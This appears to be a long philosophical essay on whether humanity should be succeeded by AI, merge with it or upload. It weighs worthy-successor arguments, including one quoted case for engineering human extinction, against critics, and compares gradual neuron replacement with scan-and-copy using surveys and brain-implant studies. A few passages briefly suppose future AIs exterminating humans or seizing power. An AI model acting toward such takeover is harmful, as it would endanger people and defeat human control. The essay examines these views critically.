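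Hanson assumes what he needs to prove when he compares AIs to space settlers. The settlers would be descendants in the ordinary sense, whereas an AI would be one only in his extended sense. But a teacher passes on a great deal of culture to students without becoming their ancestor. Even if the extended sense is legitimate, it doesn't follow that people should want what natural selection favors, and most people who use contraception have decided that they shouldn't.

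*2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion* includes the reply, made to an earlier version of Hanson's view, that human generations often differ in their values but don't usually have both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. If future AIs had both, calling them children would not make anyone safer. Hanson thinks AIs are far from having either. But he also wants people to let them choose what they become, and the more freedom they have, the less anyone can promise that they will keep valuing friendship or liberty.

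In Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, the podcaster and entrepreneur Daniel Faggella defines a "worthy successor" without relying on inheritance, as one that would exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and therefore moral value. In a *Wired* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he adds the test of whether you "would gladly prefer" that it, and not humanity, determined the future of life. Faggella expects humans to "fade out" fairly soon after artificial general intelligence arrives. He doubts that they will have much control over this but hopes for "a nice way of bowing out".

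Faggella's definition moves too quickly from capability to moral value. As Sauchelli explains, great skill at achieving goals doesn't guarantee good goals, and Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence don't require consciousness. An unconscious system could spread through galaxies without enjoying anything. Faggella's test is more demanding, since few people would gladly hand over the future to such a system, but it only works if the people applying it can tell what kind of system they are judging. In *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, Faggella describes his podcast, on which he still asks guests how to define a worthy successor.

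Derek Shiller has drawn the most extreme conclusion. Finneron-Burns quotes his argument that, if artificial beings would live much better lives than humans, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for them. The successor view doesn't require this conclusion. Parents can be delighted that their children will have better lives without thinking that they themselves should die early so their children can inherit.

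### The case for remaining human

Torres, a persistent critic of these ideas, rejects both replacement by AIs and merger with them. In 2026 the press began to use "AI successionism" for the belief that humanity should hand over the world to AI. For example, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported on an invitation-only symposium about worthy successors. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term leaves out people who want to become the successors by uploading or merging. Torres thinks uploading or merging would also end the species, and sees the two groups as arguing about which kind of extinction is best.

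Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* applies the same reasoning to Altman. It says if everyone became digital, humanity would have avoided extinction only by going extinct. This is correct if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, but it applies to uploading and not to most of what people call merging, since an implant leaves its user a human organism. Truthdig bases its reading partly on a 2016 interview in which Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version of the merge" and said he would love it, though he also had milder versions in mind.

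Torres separates two steps in the plan to create posthumans. People first create or become a new kind of being, and those beings then replace everyone else. Those who want only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks coexistence is hopeless because unmodified humans would be useless to a posthuman society and would use up resources it could put to other purposes, so they wouldn't last long.

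Torres's prediction about how posthumans would behave leaves out their reasons for keeping people they don't need. Human societies already support many people who produce nothing, because others love them or think they have rights. In the middle stage, most augmented people and uploads would probably have unmodified relatives. The prediction is more plausible for the late stage, when those ties would be weaker and many AIs might never have had any. Even then, it is a reason to expect extinction, not evidence that anyone wants it. Torres acknowledges that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would probably never say in public that the species should die out, but treats Amodei's interest in radical enhancement as part of the same outlook.

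Some statements are harder to excuse. Altman's 2017 essay presented merging as a way humans might avoid being a "biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took this to mean that machines should replace humans. That doesn't strictly follow, because a bootloader could spread superintelligence and still be around afterward, but Musk's post didn't mention human survival as part of the success.

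The philosopher Nick Agar offers a reason for wanting to stay human that doesn't rely on predictions. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) summarizes the argument of Agar's 2010 book *Humanity's End*, which criticized Hughes, Kurzweil, Bostrom and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. Agar calls his position species-relativism. It holds that people's values depend on what they are, so they have no reason to want experiences and abilities that would make them something else. Agar also expected radically enhanced beings to see their interests as separate from ours. Even if these beings were kind, he thought, people would live under a power they couldn't understand.

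A species-relativist can respond to the claim that a successor would have more value by asking who it would be more valuable to. Agar can admit that posthumans might love their lives and have good reasons to continue them, but humans wouldn't automatically share those reasons. Finneron-Burns makes a related point using Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. It can matter to people that humans, rather than robots, write symphonies, even if it makes no difference to the universe.

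Bostrom replies that species membership doesn't match "what we have reason to value". If people changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with present humans, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Sauchelli adds that a feeling of kinship needs justification before it can guide policy. People have defended many bad policies by saying they felt closer to their own kind.

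Partiality isn't always prejudice, though. Parents don't need to show that their children are better than others before putting them first, and their partiality becomes objectionable mainly when they harm other children. Someone could be partial to human life in the same way. It is harder for Agar to explain why people should be partial to their species. Parents love particular people, and in the middle stage some of those people would be uploads. A mother whose son had replaced his failing neurons with chips would have a stronger reason to side with him than with an unmodified stranger.

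Hughes, a transhumanist, points out that people have already adopted eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants without becoming a species with separate interests. A woman with a neural prosthesis for dementia would still be someone's daughter and would still vote, pay taxes and grieve. He thinks no line between human and posthuman is better than any other, so societies should ask whether a being can live with others in rough equality and under moral codes that both can understand.

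This is a better test than species for membership in a society, but the argument for it relies too much on the lack of a sharp line. The two ends can still differ, as the case of Nora and her ten augmentations showed. Agar can accept eyeglasses and the dementia prosthesis and still object to the tenth augmentation. Hughes also says that enhanced people will arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate. That may be true of implants, but someone could copy an upload thousands of times in an afternoon.

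Hughes does agree with Agar about machines. He thinks AI minds could vary far more than mammal minds do, and that few of them may be fit for citizenship. He proposes a "conservative immigration policy", under which AIs would gain legal status gradually as they earned trust. He also rejects Faggella's contest over who deserves the future. Hughes doesn't believe in objective moral truths, so he thinks no winner would be objectively better than another. He prefers a morality centered on the kinds of consciousness that create morality.

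Under Hughes's test, applied to the three stages, humanity could continue as a political community even when most of its members were not human organisms. It would not continue if AIs seized power while 98 percent of people were still unmodified. Torres would consider the survival of the species essential in both cases. Hughes and Torres could therefore disagree about whether the late stage was a success even if they agreed about almost every fact.

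### Who would be able to merge

All this assumes that people could choose. Truthdig doubts that the billionaires who controlled superintelligence would let poor people join them. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2026 that he wanted "the insane sci-fi future" to come true "for all of us", but Truthdig predicts that this future would exclude 99 percent of the population, and eventually humanity itself. It also says that most people wouldn't want to upload, partly because an autocrat could torture a digital mind forever.

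These complaints are compatible, because people who don't want to upload can still lose a lot if others do. A farmer who declined to upload and a farmer who couldn't afford to would both live under the power of those who had uploaded. Giving everybody access would help only the second farmer. Both would need rights that an uploaded majority or elite couldn't take away.

Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* compares transhumanism with eugenics. The investor Peter Thiel has said he wants people to be able to alter their hearts, minds and entire bodies. The article argues that twentieth-century eugenicists wanted certain groups to dominate within the species, while transhumanists like Thiel apparently want to create a new species to rule. The comparison fits a program that only a few people could join and that left them in charge, but it fits much less well if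 the treatment is optional and available to everyone.

Hughes says that democracies can fund enhancements and distribute them fairly. They have done this with vaccines, though slowly and unevenly between countries. He thinks the real danger is the power some people already have, and he calls billionaires the hostile posthumans of the present, with surveillance, lawyers and political influence as their enhancements. This is a good reason to worry about wealth, but it also makes Truthdig's prediction more believable, because if the very rich can already escape democratic control, it isn't clear how democracies would make them share far more valuable enhancements.

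Unequal access matters less to someone who cares only about successors. If a worthy successor would justify the end of humanity, it makes little difference how many humans joined it first. Hanson, however, makes an exception for people whose descendants would be badly suited to space. That exception could also apply to anyone who expected to have no place in a world of AIs, so by his reasoning they might be right to resist.

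Unequal access would also affect whether the mixed population was one people. If the last 3 percent remained unmodified by choice, and kept their votes and their friends, they might resemble a religious minority that avoids modern technology. If that 3 percent were instead unmodified because they were poor, and uploads owned everything, the population would be closer to a conquered country than to a changed nation.

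The two sides come closest to agreeing when everyone has a real choice. Suppose nobody kills, coerces or excludes anyone, and unmodified humans dwindle over centuries because most children decide to augment themselves or upload. Torres distinguishes going extinct, a process, from being extinct, the state that follows. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of suffering and early death would have little to object to, provided uploading isn't itself a form of death. Someone who welcomes successors to humanity would have no objection if the uploads were conscious and had good lives.

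Someone who shares Agar's attachment to human life could still regret the change. Speakers of a dying language may grieve its loss even if each child who switched to a larger language had good reasons. They can fairly ask for schools and broadcasts to keep it alive, but not for the state to stop their children from learning other languages. In a mixed population, people attached to unmodified human life could make similar requests, starting with land, an income, and legal rights that didn't depend on their being useful.

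## Whether gradual replacement differs from copying

If most people chose to upload, whether they survived might depend on the method. Many people would let surgeons replace their neurons with artificial ones a few at a time but would refuse a scan that destroyed the brain, because they think the scan would only make a copy. Chalmers leans toward this view. It is harder to defend if both methods produce exactly the same artificial brain.

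### Distance and speed

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that either both methods preserve the person or neither does. They assume that both work perfectly, since their opponents grant this and still consider the scan fatal. Scan-and-copy usually ends with a program on a computer, while gradual replacement produces a network of artificial neurons. To remove this difference, they imagine engineers using the scan to build an identical network.

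They connect the two methods through a third, instant replacement. Billions of tiny devices enter the brain, and each settles beside one neuron and learns to do its job. Then someone flips a master switch and all the devices take over at once. The argument runs:

1. People survive scan-and-copy only if they survive instant replacement, and vice versa.
2. People survive instant replacement only if they survive gradual replacement, and vice versa.
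3. Therefore people survive scan-and-copy only if they survive gradual replacement, and vice versa.

Wiley and Koene defend the first premise by arguing that scan-and-copy differs from instant replacement mainly in distance. A device can't occupy the same space as its neuron, so even instant replacement moves each neuron's work by 10 to 100 microns. Scan-and-copy moves it a few meters or more. If distance mattered, either the person would die at an exact distance, or there would be a range of distances in which the new brain held part of the old person and part of a new one. Wiley and Koene find both ideas hard to believe because the finished brains would be identical. They suspect that a move of microns seems safe only because people can't see a distance that small.

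They add that the tiny shifts in a whole brain add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometers, and ask what difference a few meters across a room could make. This comparison is unfair because it sums the distance over all the neurons in only one of the two cases. Moving the work of 86 billion neurons by one meter would total 86 million kilometers. However, their main point about distance doesn't depend on the sum.

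The argument for the second premise varies the speed of replacement. Replacing a whole brain would take about 1,000 days at 1,000 neurons a second, 100 days at 10,000 a second, and one day at a million a second. As in Chalmers's version, the speed could keep increasing until the surgeons replaced every neuron at once. Anyone who thinks only slow replacement is safe must again accept either an exact speed at which replacement becomes fatal or a range of speeds at which the person partly survives. No examination of the finished brain could show how fast the surgeons had worked, so Wiley and Koene think the simplest theory is that speed doesn't matter.

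This argument may sound like the bad argument that a single grain of sand is a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees a single grain is not a heap, so the change must happen somewhere, whereas people disagree about whether slow and instant replacement differ at all. Their reply is fair, but it fails if there is an independent reason to think the two kinds of replacement differ.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that anyone survives. Wiley and Koene think people survive all three procedures, partly because we already treat a book as one thing with many copies, an analogy much like Walker's. But someone who is sure that a scan kills could accept the argument and conclude that gradual replacement kills too.

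Wiley and Koene mostly set aside scans that leave the original alive, the kind that leads many people to think of uploads as copies. They point out that devices inside the skull could also build a duplicate without harming the brain, so the possibility of duplication doesn't count only against scanning. When the original survives, they prefer to say that one mind has branched into two. Their main critic, the philosopher Clas Weber, also denies in *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) that the prospect of multiple copies defeats optimism about uploading.

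### Why the route might matter

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025), Weber defends the view that people could survive gradual replacement but not the other two procedures. He starts from ordinary objects, for which the speed of replacement seems to matter. A car survives years of repairs, but if mechanics threw away all its parts overnight and built the same model from new ones, the owner would get a new car.

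Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, or causation within a single object. For example, a rock is round today largely because it was round yesterday. Suppose one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled centuries ago, and restorers put all its original matter back in the same arrangement. Weber says they would have made a replica, because the old statue did too little to cause the new one. Olson suggested a similar reason why material things can't go out of existence and come back.

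The statue also shows why identical results aren't enough. Wiley and Koene repeatedly stress that the finished brains would be the same, atom for atom, but a perfect duplicate of Dave with no causal connection to him would have no claim to be Dave. So a brain's origin must matter to some extent, and the dispute is about which kinds of causal connection are enough for the result to be Dave.

In Weber's account, the speed of replacement matters because a new part takes time to become an established part of the object. He measures immanent causation by the share of established parts among those that produce the object's next state. In his example, an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three units of time to become established. If someone replaces one part per unit of time, three parts are new at any moment and the level of immanent causation is 97 percent. Replacing five per unit lowers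 it to 85 percent, replacing ten lowers it to 70 percent, and replacing all 100 at once lowers it to zero.

During gradual replacement, each chip works alongside the remaining neurons and becomes part of the brain. Weber concludes that a single brain slowly changes from biological to silicon. In instant replacement, the chips have only monitored the brain, so one brain ends and another begins.

The weakest part of this account is that Weber gives no figure for how long a chip would need to become established, though this makes an enormous difference. The table applies his method to 86 billion neurons, using two arbitrary guesses for that time.

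| Time to replace the brain | Neurons per second | New chips at the end, if joining takes a second | New chips at the end, if joining takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 days | 1,000 | Under 0.001% | 0.004% |
| About 100 days | 10,000 | Under 0.001% | 0.04% |
| About 1 day | 1 million | 0.001% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 24 million | 0.03% | 100% |
| 1 minute | 1.4 billion | 1.7% | 100% |
| An instant | All at once | 100% | 100% |

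If a chip joins the brain within a second, replacing the whole brain in a minute is nearly as good as taking almost three years. If joining takes an hour, an hour-long operation is no better than an instant one. Weber gives a reason to distinguish gradual from instant replacement, but no reason for a patient to insist that it take years.

It is also unclear why the devices should count as outside Dave's brain until someone flips the switch. They learned what to do from his neurons, so his brain did help cause the state of the silicon one. Weber has to say that this is the wrong kind of cause, because the devices had played no active part in the brain's work. But if each device had taken over from its neuron for an hour during the previous year and then handed the work back, all of them would have been active parts of the brain, and by Weber's reasoning Dave might survive the switch. It is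 hard to believe that his survival could depend on such a rehearsal.

Applying a conclusion about brains to people also requires assuming that a person survives only if the same brain continues, whether it is made of cells or chips. Some versions of the psychological account require this, while others allow memories and character to pass to a new brain by any cause. Weber says the stricter version is arguably the standard view. The 2009 survey that Chalmers cites gives some reason for doubt, because most supporters of the psychological account favored the view that a person survives the teletransporter, which builds a new brain. A continuing brain might not be enough for survival either, because the chips might not keep Dave's mental life going. Weber assumes they would if they had the right functions, which is a common but disputed view.

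Weber notes that the biological account can also favor gradual replacement over scanning, since chips inside the skull might leave the rest of the organism alive while a destructive scan might not. But instant replacement would also leave the organism alive, so this argument gives a patient no reason to prefer gradual replacement to instant replacement.

Weber accepts that his view requires either a sharp line or borderline cases of survival. He thinks we already have to accept one or the other for trees and cars, and that people resist doing so in their own case because they imagine the procedure from the inside. Our inability to imagine half having an experience doesn't show that survival is always definite. This weakens Wiley and Koene's objection, but it also means that someone could wake up from an operation without there being any fact about whether they had survived it.

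### An unbroken physical chain

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, suggests another way to distinguish gradual replacement from copying. Khadangi asks which physical process an AI's experiences would belong to if it had any. One condition is that later states of the process must come from earlier ones through an unbroken chain of physical causes. The parts may all change, and the process may even stop for a while, as long as something physical carries its state forward. The chain breaks if the process ends and someone rebuilds it solely from a detached record.

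Khadangi's criterion is for AI systems, but it might also apply to uploading. Gradual replacement would keep the chain intact, and instant replacement probably would too, since the devices take over directly from working neurons. A scan of a dead brain would break the chain, because engineers would build the new brain from a record.

| Procedure | Wiley and Koene | Weber | Khadangi's criterion applied to a brain |
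|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement | Survival | Survival possible | Chain intact |
| Instant replacement | Survival | No survival | Chain probably intact |
| Scan-and-copy | Survival | No survival | Chain broken |

Weber therefore rejects Wiley and Koene's claim about speed, while Khadangi's criterion counts against their claim that scanning and instant replacement differ only in distance. Khadangi's criterion avoids Weber's problem of how long a chip takes to join the brain, but it has to distinguish carrying a state forward from recording it. Khadangi allows a running process to migrate to another machine, but migration ordinarily means copying the process's memory to the new machine and stopping it on the old one. A brain scan is also a physical, causal link between Dave's brain and the upload, and if his brain had been different, the upload would have been too.

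Khadangi also ran an experiment in which a program saved the state of a language model, shut down the process and resumed from the saved state in a new one. In all 12 trials, with four different models, the new process matched an uninterrupted run exactly. The experiment doesn't show that the interruption matters, because Khadangi counts it as a break by definition. Wiley and Koene would say that a theory should do without a difference nobody can detect in the result. But the shutdown itself is a physical event that anyone could observe, even though no experiment can test whether such an event ends a subject's existence.

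Preferring gradual replacement is therefore consistent, though it requires a debatable claim about causes. None of these three views makes scanning the safer choice, so someone who can't decide among the views has a reason to choose gradual replacement if the results would be equally good, as Weber says he would. This is a much weaker position than certainty that the scan would kill.

### How experts divide

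*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of a 2020 survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed. On personal identity, 43.7 percent accepted or leaned toward the psychological view, 19.1 percent the biological view and 14.9 percent the further-fact view, while 26.6 percent gave another answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About 1,000 of them also answered a question about mind uploading, which the survey described as a brain "replaced by digital emulation".

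| Procedure | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Far more philosophers thought uploading would be death than held the biological view, so many must have had other reasons. One may be doubt about digital consciousness, since only 39.2 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. Such doubt would also help explain why more philosophers thought a person would survive the teletransporter, which produces a living body. In 2009, fewer philosophers chose death than survival for the teletransporter, but this is not good evidence that opinion has shifted, because the 2020 survey covered a broader group and left out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue.

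People who work on biostasis, the preservation of the dead for possible revival, are much more optimistic. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 of them to answer a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. One question asked what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done as well as possible. Sixteen (73 percent) at least leaned toward thinking it would revive them and allow their experience to continue, five (23 percent) at least leaned against, and one was unsure.

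The sample is tiny, and McKenzie and colleagues recruited it from conference speakers and their own professional networks. Practitioners also have financial reasons for optimism. McKenzie and colleagues cite another survey in which only about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Neither the philosophers nor the practitioners had to compare gradual with sudden replacement, so these figures don't show how many experts think the difference matters.

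The difference matters a great deal to anyone who dies before gradual replacement is available. A preserved brain has no working neurons for chips to take over from, so emulating it would have to start with a scan. The practitioners gave emulation an average 62 percent chance of ever being technically able to revive people preserved by 2025. They gave 53 percent to molecular nanotechnology, which might take the brain apart and rebuild it, like Michelangelo's statue. Someone who shares Weber's view would have to hope that doctors could repair the original tissue cell by cell, which the practitioners gave a 23 percent chance.

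## Whether a change of values makes a different person

Wiley, Koene and Weber argue about procedures that leave a mind working exactly as before. A merger could preserve most of a mind but change what it cares about. Suppose technicians make two faulty emulations of Ruth. One has all her memories, including the quarrel with her brother, but doesn't care about him or anyone else. The other has lost most of her past but is as kind as she was, and wants to make peace as soon as someone tells it about the quarrel. If survival depends on how many psychological links remain, the emulation with the memories may be closer to Ruth. But her brother would probably feel he had his sister back only when he talked to the kind one.

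Psychologists have good evidence that many people judge identity largely by moral character, and so would agree with him. This evidence doesn't show that someone with new values is literally a different person, or that losing one's values is as bad as dying.

### How people judge a changed mind

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online experiments with Americans. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who has a car accident in 2049, after which surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain. Depending on the version, Jim wakes up unchanged, or has lost his ability to recognize objects, his memories, all his desires or his moral conscience. Readers rated how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.3 if Jim was unchanged, 2.7 if he couldn't recognize objects, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories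 or his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience.

On average, readers leaned only slightly toward thinking that a man who remembered nothing of his life was still Jim, and that a man without a conscience was not.

Three of the other experiments also used rating scales. Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 people how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. They asked 79 people how much various changes would alter the true self of a friend they hadn't seen for 40 years. Another 318 people imagined Jim's soul moving into a new body and rated how likely each trait was to go with it.

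| Kind of trait | Change if a pill removes it (0–100%) | Change to an aging friend's true self (0–100%) | Goes with the soul (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 61 | 62 | 4.7 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 | Not tested |
| Memory | 39 | 36 | 4.2 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 | 4.1 |
| Basic thinking skills | Not tested | 38 | Not tested |
| Perception | 38 | 30 | 2.4 |

In the remaining experiment, 118 people saw pairs of traits and chose the one they thought more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose honesty in 89 percent of its pairings and intelligence in 38 percent.

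Memories counted for more when they involved other people. On average, respondents said that a pill that erased memories of commuting would change someone by 22 percent, and one that erased cherished memories of time with parents by 53 percent. Losing the ability to recognize celebrities scored 19 percent, compared with 69 percent for losing the ability to recognize loved ones. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people keep track of individuals partly to know whom they can trust and cooperate with, so they pay most attention to the traits that predict this.

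The results are about moral values, which are only some of the things people care about. Removing someone's empathy scored 64 percent, compared with 36 percent for removing a wish to become a doctor and 29 percent for removing a love of rock music. Even losing every desire made Jim seem less changed than losing his conscience did. Most people would probably not think a merger had replaced someone if it gave them new ambitions and tastes but left them kind and honest.

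The basic finding seems solid. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists a 2025 replication by Feldman and Wong as successful. But according to *Investigating the Moral Self*, people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight, and sometimes none. People may judge identity by whatever they value in others.

### What families see

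Jim is imaginary, but dementia changes real people. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients, recruited through online support groups. About three-quarters were the patient's spouse or partner. The patients had one of three diseases:

- **Frontotemporal dementia** (76 patients) can make people dishonest, tactless and indifferent to others. A review, *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, found that patients with the form that mainly affects behavior often regard accidental harm as intentional and attempted harm as permissible.
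- **Alzheimer's disease** (114 patients) is best known for destroying memory.
- **ALS** (58 patients) mainly affects movement, so it served as a comparison.

| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1–5) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Seems like a stranger (1–4) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Depth of the changes (0–100) | 54 | 75 | 81 |
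| Effect on daily functioning (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Strohminger and Nichols combined the answers about identity into one score. On that score, frontotemporal dementia and ALS differed by 1.54 standard deviations, a very large gap. Alzheimer's and ALS differed by 1.05, and the two dementias by 0.45. The severity of illness doesn't explain these differences, because families reported about the same effect on daily functioning in all three groups.

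A statistical model then estimated how much each symptom contributed. If one patient's moral traits had changed by one standard deviation more than another's, the first patient scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on identity change. The figure for language problems was 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in personality traits unrelated to morality, such as humor and curiosity, made almost no difference.

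However, the same relative rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity. A woman who feels that she lives with a stranger may remember her husband as having been more honest than he was. The evidence that memory doesn't matter is also weaker than it looks. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the coefficient was a little over 0.5 for moral change and 0.28 for memory loss. The memory result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.097), but with only 114 patients the study could easily have missed a real effect. But *Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced* also found no correlation between patients' memory problems and how far their spouses felt that the relationship had continued.

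### Whether the judgments are about identity

Starmans and Bloom objected in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many such experiments confuse being the same person with being similar. A woman who calls her husband a different man since his illness doesn't believe that someone else has taken his place. In the study of families, 79 percent of the relatives saw the patient every day, presumably because they thought the patient was still their husband, mother or friend. When people first practice the distinction on simple objects, their answers about people who have changed are mostly about similarity.

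De Freitas (2018) replied that the simplest reading of all the findings is that people take moral goodness to define a person: "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person." The best evidence for this reading comes from studying obligations, since a promise to one twin isn't owed to the other, however alike they are. *The moral self and moral duties* examined what people would owe someone who had changed after a brain transplant, and concluded that similarity alone couldn't explain the answers. But its design couldn't fully separate similarity from identity either.

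Even if people do mean numerical identity, they could be wrong about it. None of the four main accounts of identity gives much reason to think that a change of morals ends a person. The man with frontotemporal dementia is the same organism as before. Nobody else has a better claim to continue him, and his moral decline by itself leaves most of his psychological links in place. If identity is a further fact, nothing suggests that it depends on moral character.

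One could reply that the theories should change to fit ordinary judgments. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* presents the experiments as a welcome challenge to the weight given to philosophers' intuitions, and notes that psychological theories don't properly explain why some traits should count more than others. The complaint is fair, since philosophers also test their theories against imaginary cases. But ordinary intuitions can correct a theory of numerical identity only if they are about numerical identity, and Starmans and Bloom doubt that they are.

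### Better selves and worse ones

*One—But Not the Same* cites a 2015 finding by Tobia that people were more inclined to call someone the same person after their character had improved than after it had got worse. The difference can be small. In Strohminger and Nichols's experiment about the aging friend, participants rated the friend as 65 percent changed, on average, by seven changes for the worse, such as becoming cruel or racist. The average was 60 percent for seven mostly admirable changes, such as becoming generous or forgiving, so a friend who became much kinder would still seem greatly changed.

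The difference is clearer when researchers ask which changes bring out someone's true self. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two earlier experiments, this time with 803 Americans. Participants thought people showed more of their true selves when they became morally better than when they became worse. The direction of the change accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in answers, after allowing for other factors. Participants also saw more of the true self in changes that fitted their own political morals, an effect that accounted for about 35 percent of the variation, compared with 4 percent in the original experiment.

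Suppose an exocortex turns Nora, the teacher with ten augmentations, from a conservative into a liberal. Her liberal friends will tend to say that she has found herself, and her conservative friends that the machine has changed who she is. These judgments seem to depend partly on whether the observer approves of the change, but whether Nora still exists can't depend on that. This is a strong reason to doubt that such judgments track numerical identity.

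Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* describes findings that people regard many nonhuman things, as well as humans, as good in essence. If these findings hold, the belief in a good true self may come from a general habit of assuming that things have a hidden nature.

Some of the difference between the diseases might have the same cause. In a small study, *The association between lifelong personality and clinical phenotype in the FTD-ALS spectrum*, caregivers rated ALS patients as kinder than before they became ill. If that is common, families of ALS patients may see much moral change without feeling they have lost anyone. But ALS leaves many patients' minds largely intact, which would explain the same answers more simply.

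For anyone considering a merger, the practical danger is that people will treat a change of values as a threat to identity only when they dislike the change. They would soon complain that an implant was replacing its users if it made them callous, but they might say it was helping users become themselves if it moved them just as far toward their friends' opinions.

### People who have lived with implants

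Brain implants offer some direct evidence. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a 2021 *New Yorker* article, describes patients who received deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses into the brain to treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. In a 2006 French study, 65 percent of patients had a marriage or relationship break down within two years of the operation, and 64 percent wanted to leave their careers. Yet their intellect was unchanged, and their anxiety and depression were no worse. One patient felt like an electronic doll. The article also describes a woman who became so impulsive that her family told her they grieved for the person she had been.

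These look more like changes of values than a steadier hand does. But the article mentions no comparison group, and serious illness strains marriages and careers even without an implant. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert, who has interviewed many people with implants, suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness and could not adjust when it receded. In that case the patient's deepest values might not have changed, and better health would have given them new choices. In another study, of 17 people with these implants, Gilbert and colleagues found that those who felt most alienated by their illness before surgery felt most estranged from themselves afterward.

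It is hard to tell how common such changes are. Most patients benefit from deep brain stimulation, and there are occasional reports of strange behavior. But Gilbert says companies don't have to publish failed trials, which makes the overall results look about 99 percent positive. He also says he sometimes stops hearing from patients who did badly. Interviews tend to make the changes seem more common, because people repeat the most striking stories. *Deep Brain Stimulation and the human-machine synthesis* argues that researchers have always concentrated on side effects and possible changes in personality and identity, and have neglected what it is like to live joined to a machine.

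The best-known account of living that way comes from a trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. The company NeuroVista gave it to 15 people in Australia. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, software learned each patient's patterns, and a handheld unit flashed and beeped when a seizure was likely. The implant didn't stimulate the brain. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement*, asking how the implant had affected them.

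Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. One of these, Patient 1, said the device hadn't changed him as a person, while Patient 4 mostly ignored it. Patient 6 said "it became me" and "with this device I found myself". Patient 3 had always avoided thinking of herself as epileptic. The constant alarms made her feel sick all the time and different from everyone else, and she became depressed.

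Patient 6 appears to be Rita Leggett, whom the *New Yorker* article describes. She had epilepsy from birth, and had broken her jaw and lost memories because of her seizures. The implant warned her when to take medication, and she stopped having seizures. She told the magazine that she and the device "became one". Another patient, Hannah Galvin, whose story closely matches Patient 3's, felt as if someone else were in her head. Her device was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day.

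Both women had the same kind of implant. The one whose life improved said she had found herself, and the one whose life got worse felt invaded. Outside observers show the same pattern when they judge other people, so neither report is good evidence about numerical identity. Leggett also described gaining confidence, sleep and the ability to make decisions, but she didn't describe coming to care about different things. Her case shows how deeply a device can alter someone's sense of self just by giving them information, but it is little evidence about values.

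NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and surgeons removed Leggett's implant. She felt she had left part of herself behind, and still wept about it more than six years later. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) followed one patient from the trial for six years and found lasting trauma after the removal. They argue that removing the device deprived her of new abilities to act and may have infringed her rights.

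Gilbert believes that a new person emerged when Leggett and her device began working together. Taken literally, this would mean that removing the device ended someone's life. But the woman who says "I miss my device" remembers having it and knows what she lost, so someone must have survived to miss it. Losing an ability that one's whole life depends on can be a terrible harm without being a death. Other patients could also suffer such a loss. Vooijs and colleagues (2025) point out that implants can lose function over time, experimental treatments can stop for lack of money, and removal carries surgical risks.

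People who use implants to control machines also differ in whether the machine feels like part of them. Kögel and colleagues interviewed nine users of brain-computer interfaces for *What is it like to use a BCI?*. Neil said it usually felt like using a tool. Nicole came to think of her brain as the most important part of her, since it still worked while her body was failing. *Consent in flux*, which discusses the same interviews, quotes her as saying that on about the second day of training the robotic arm "became my arm". When the system made mistakes, users tended to blame themselves. These users had come to include the machine in their sense of who was acting, but they don't seem to have adopted new goals from it.

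### What a person loses with their values

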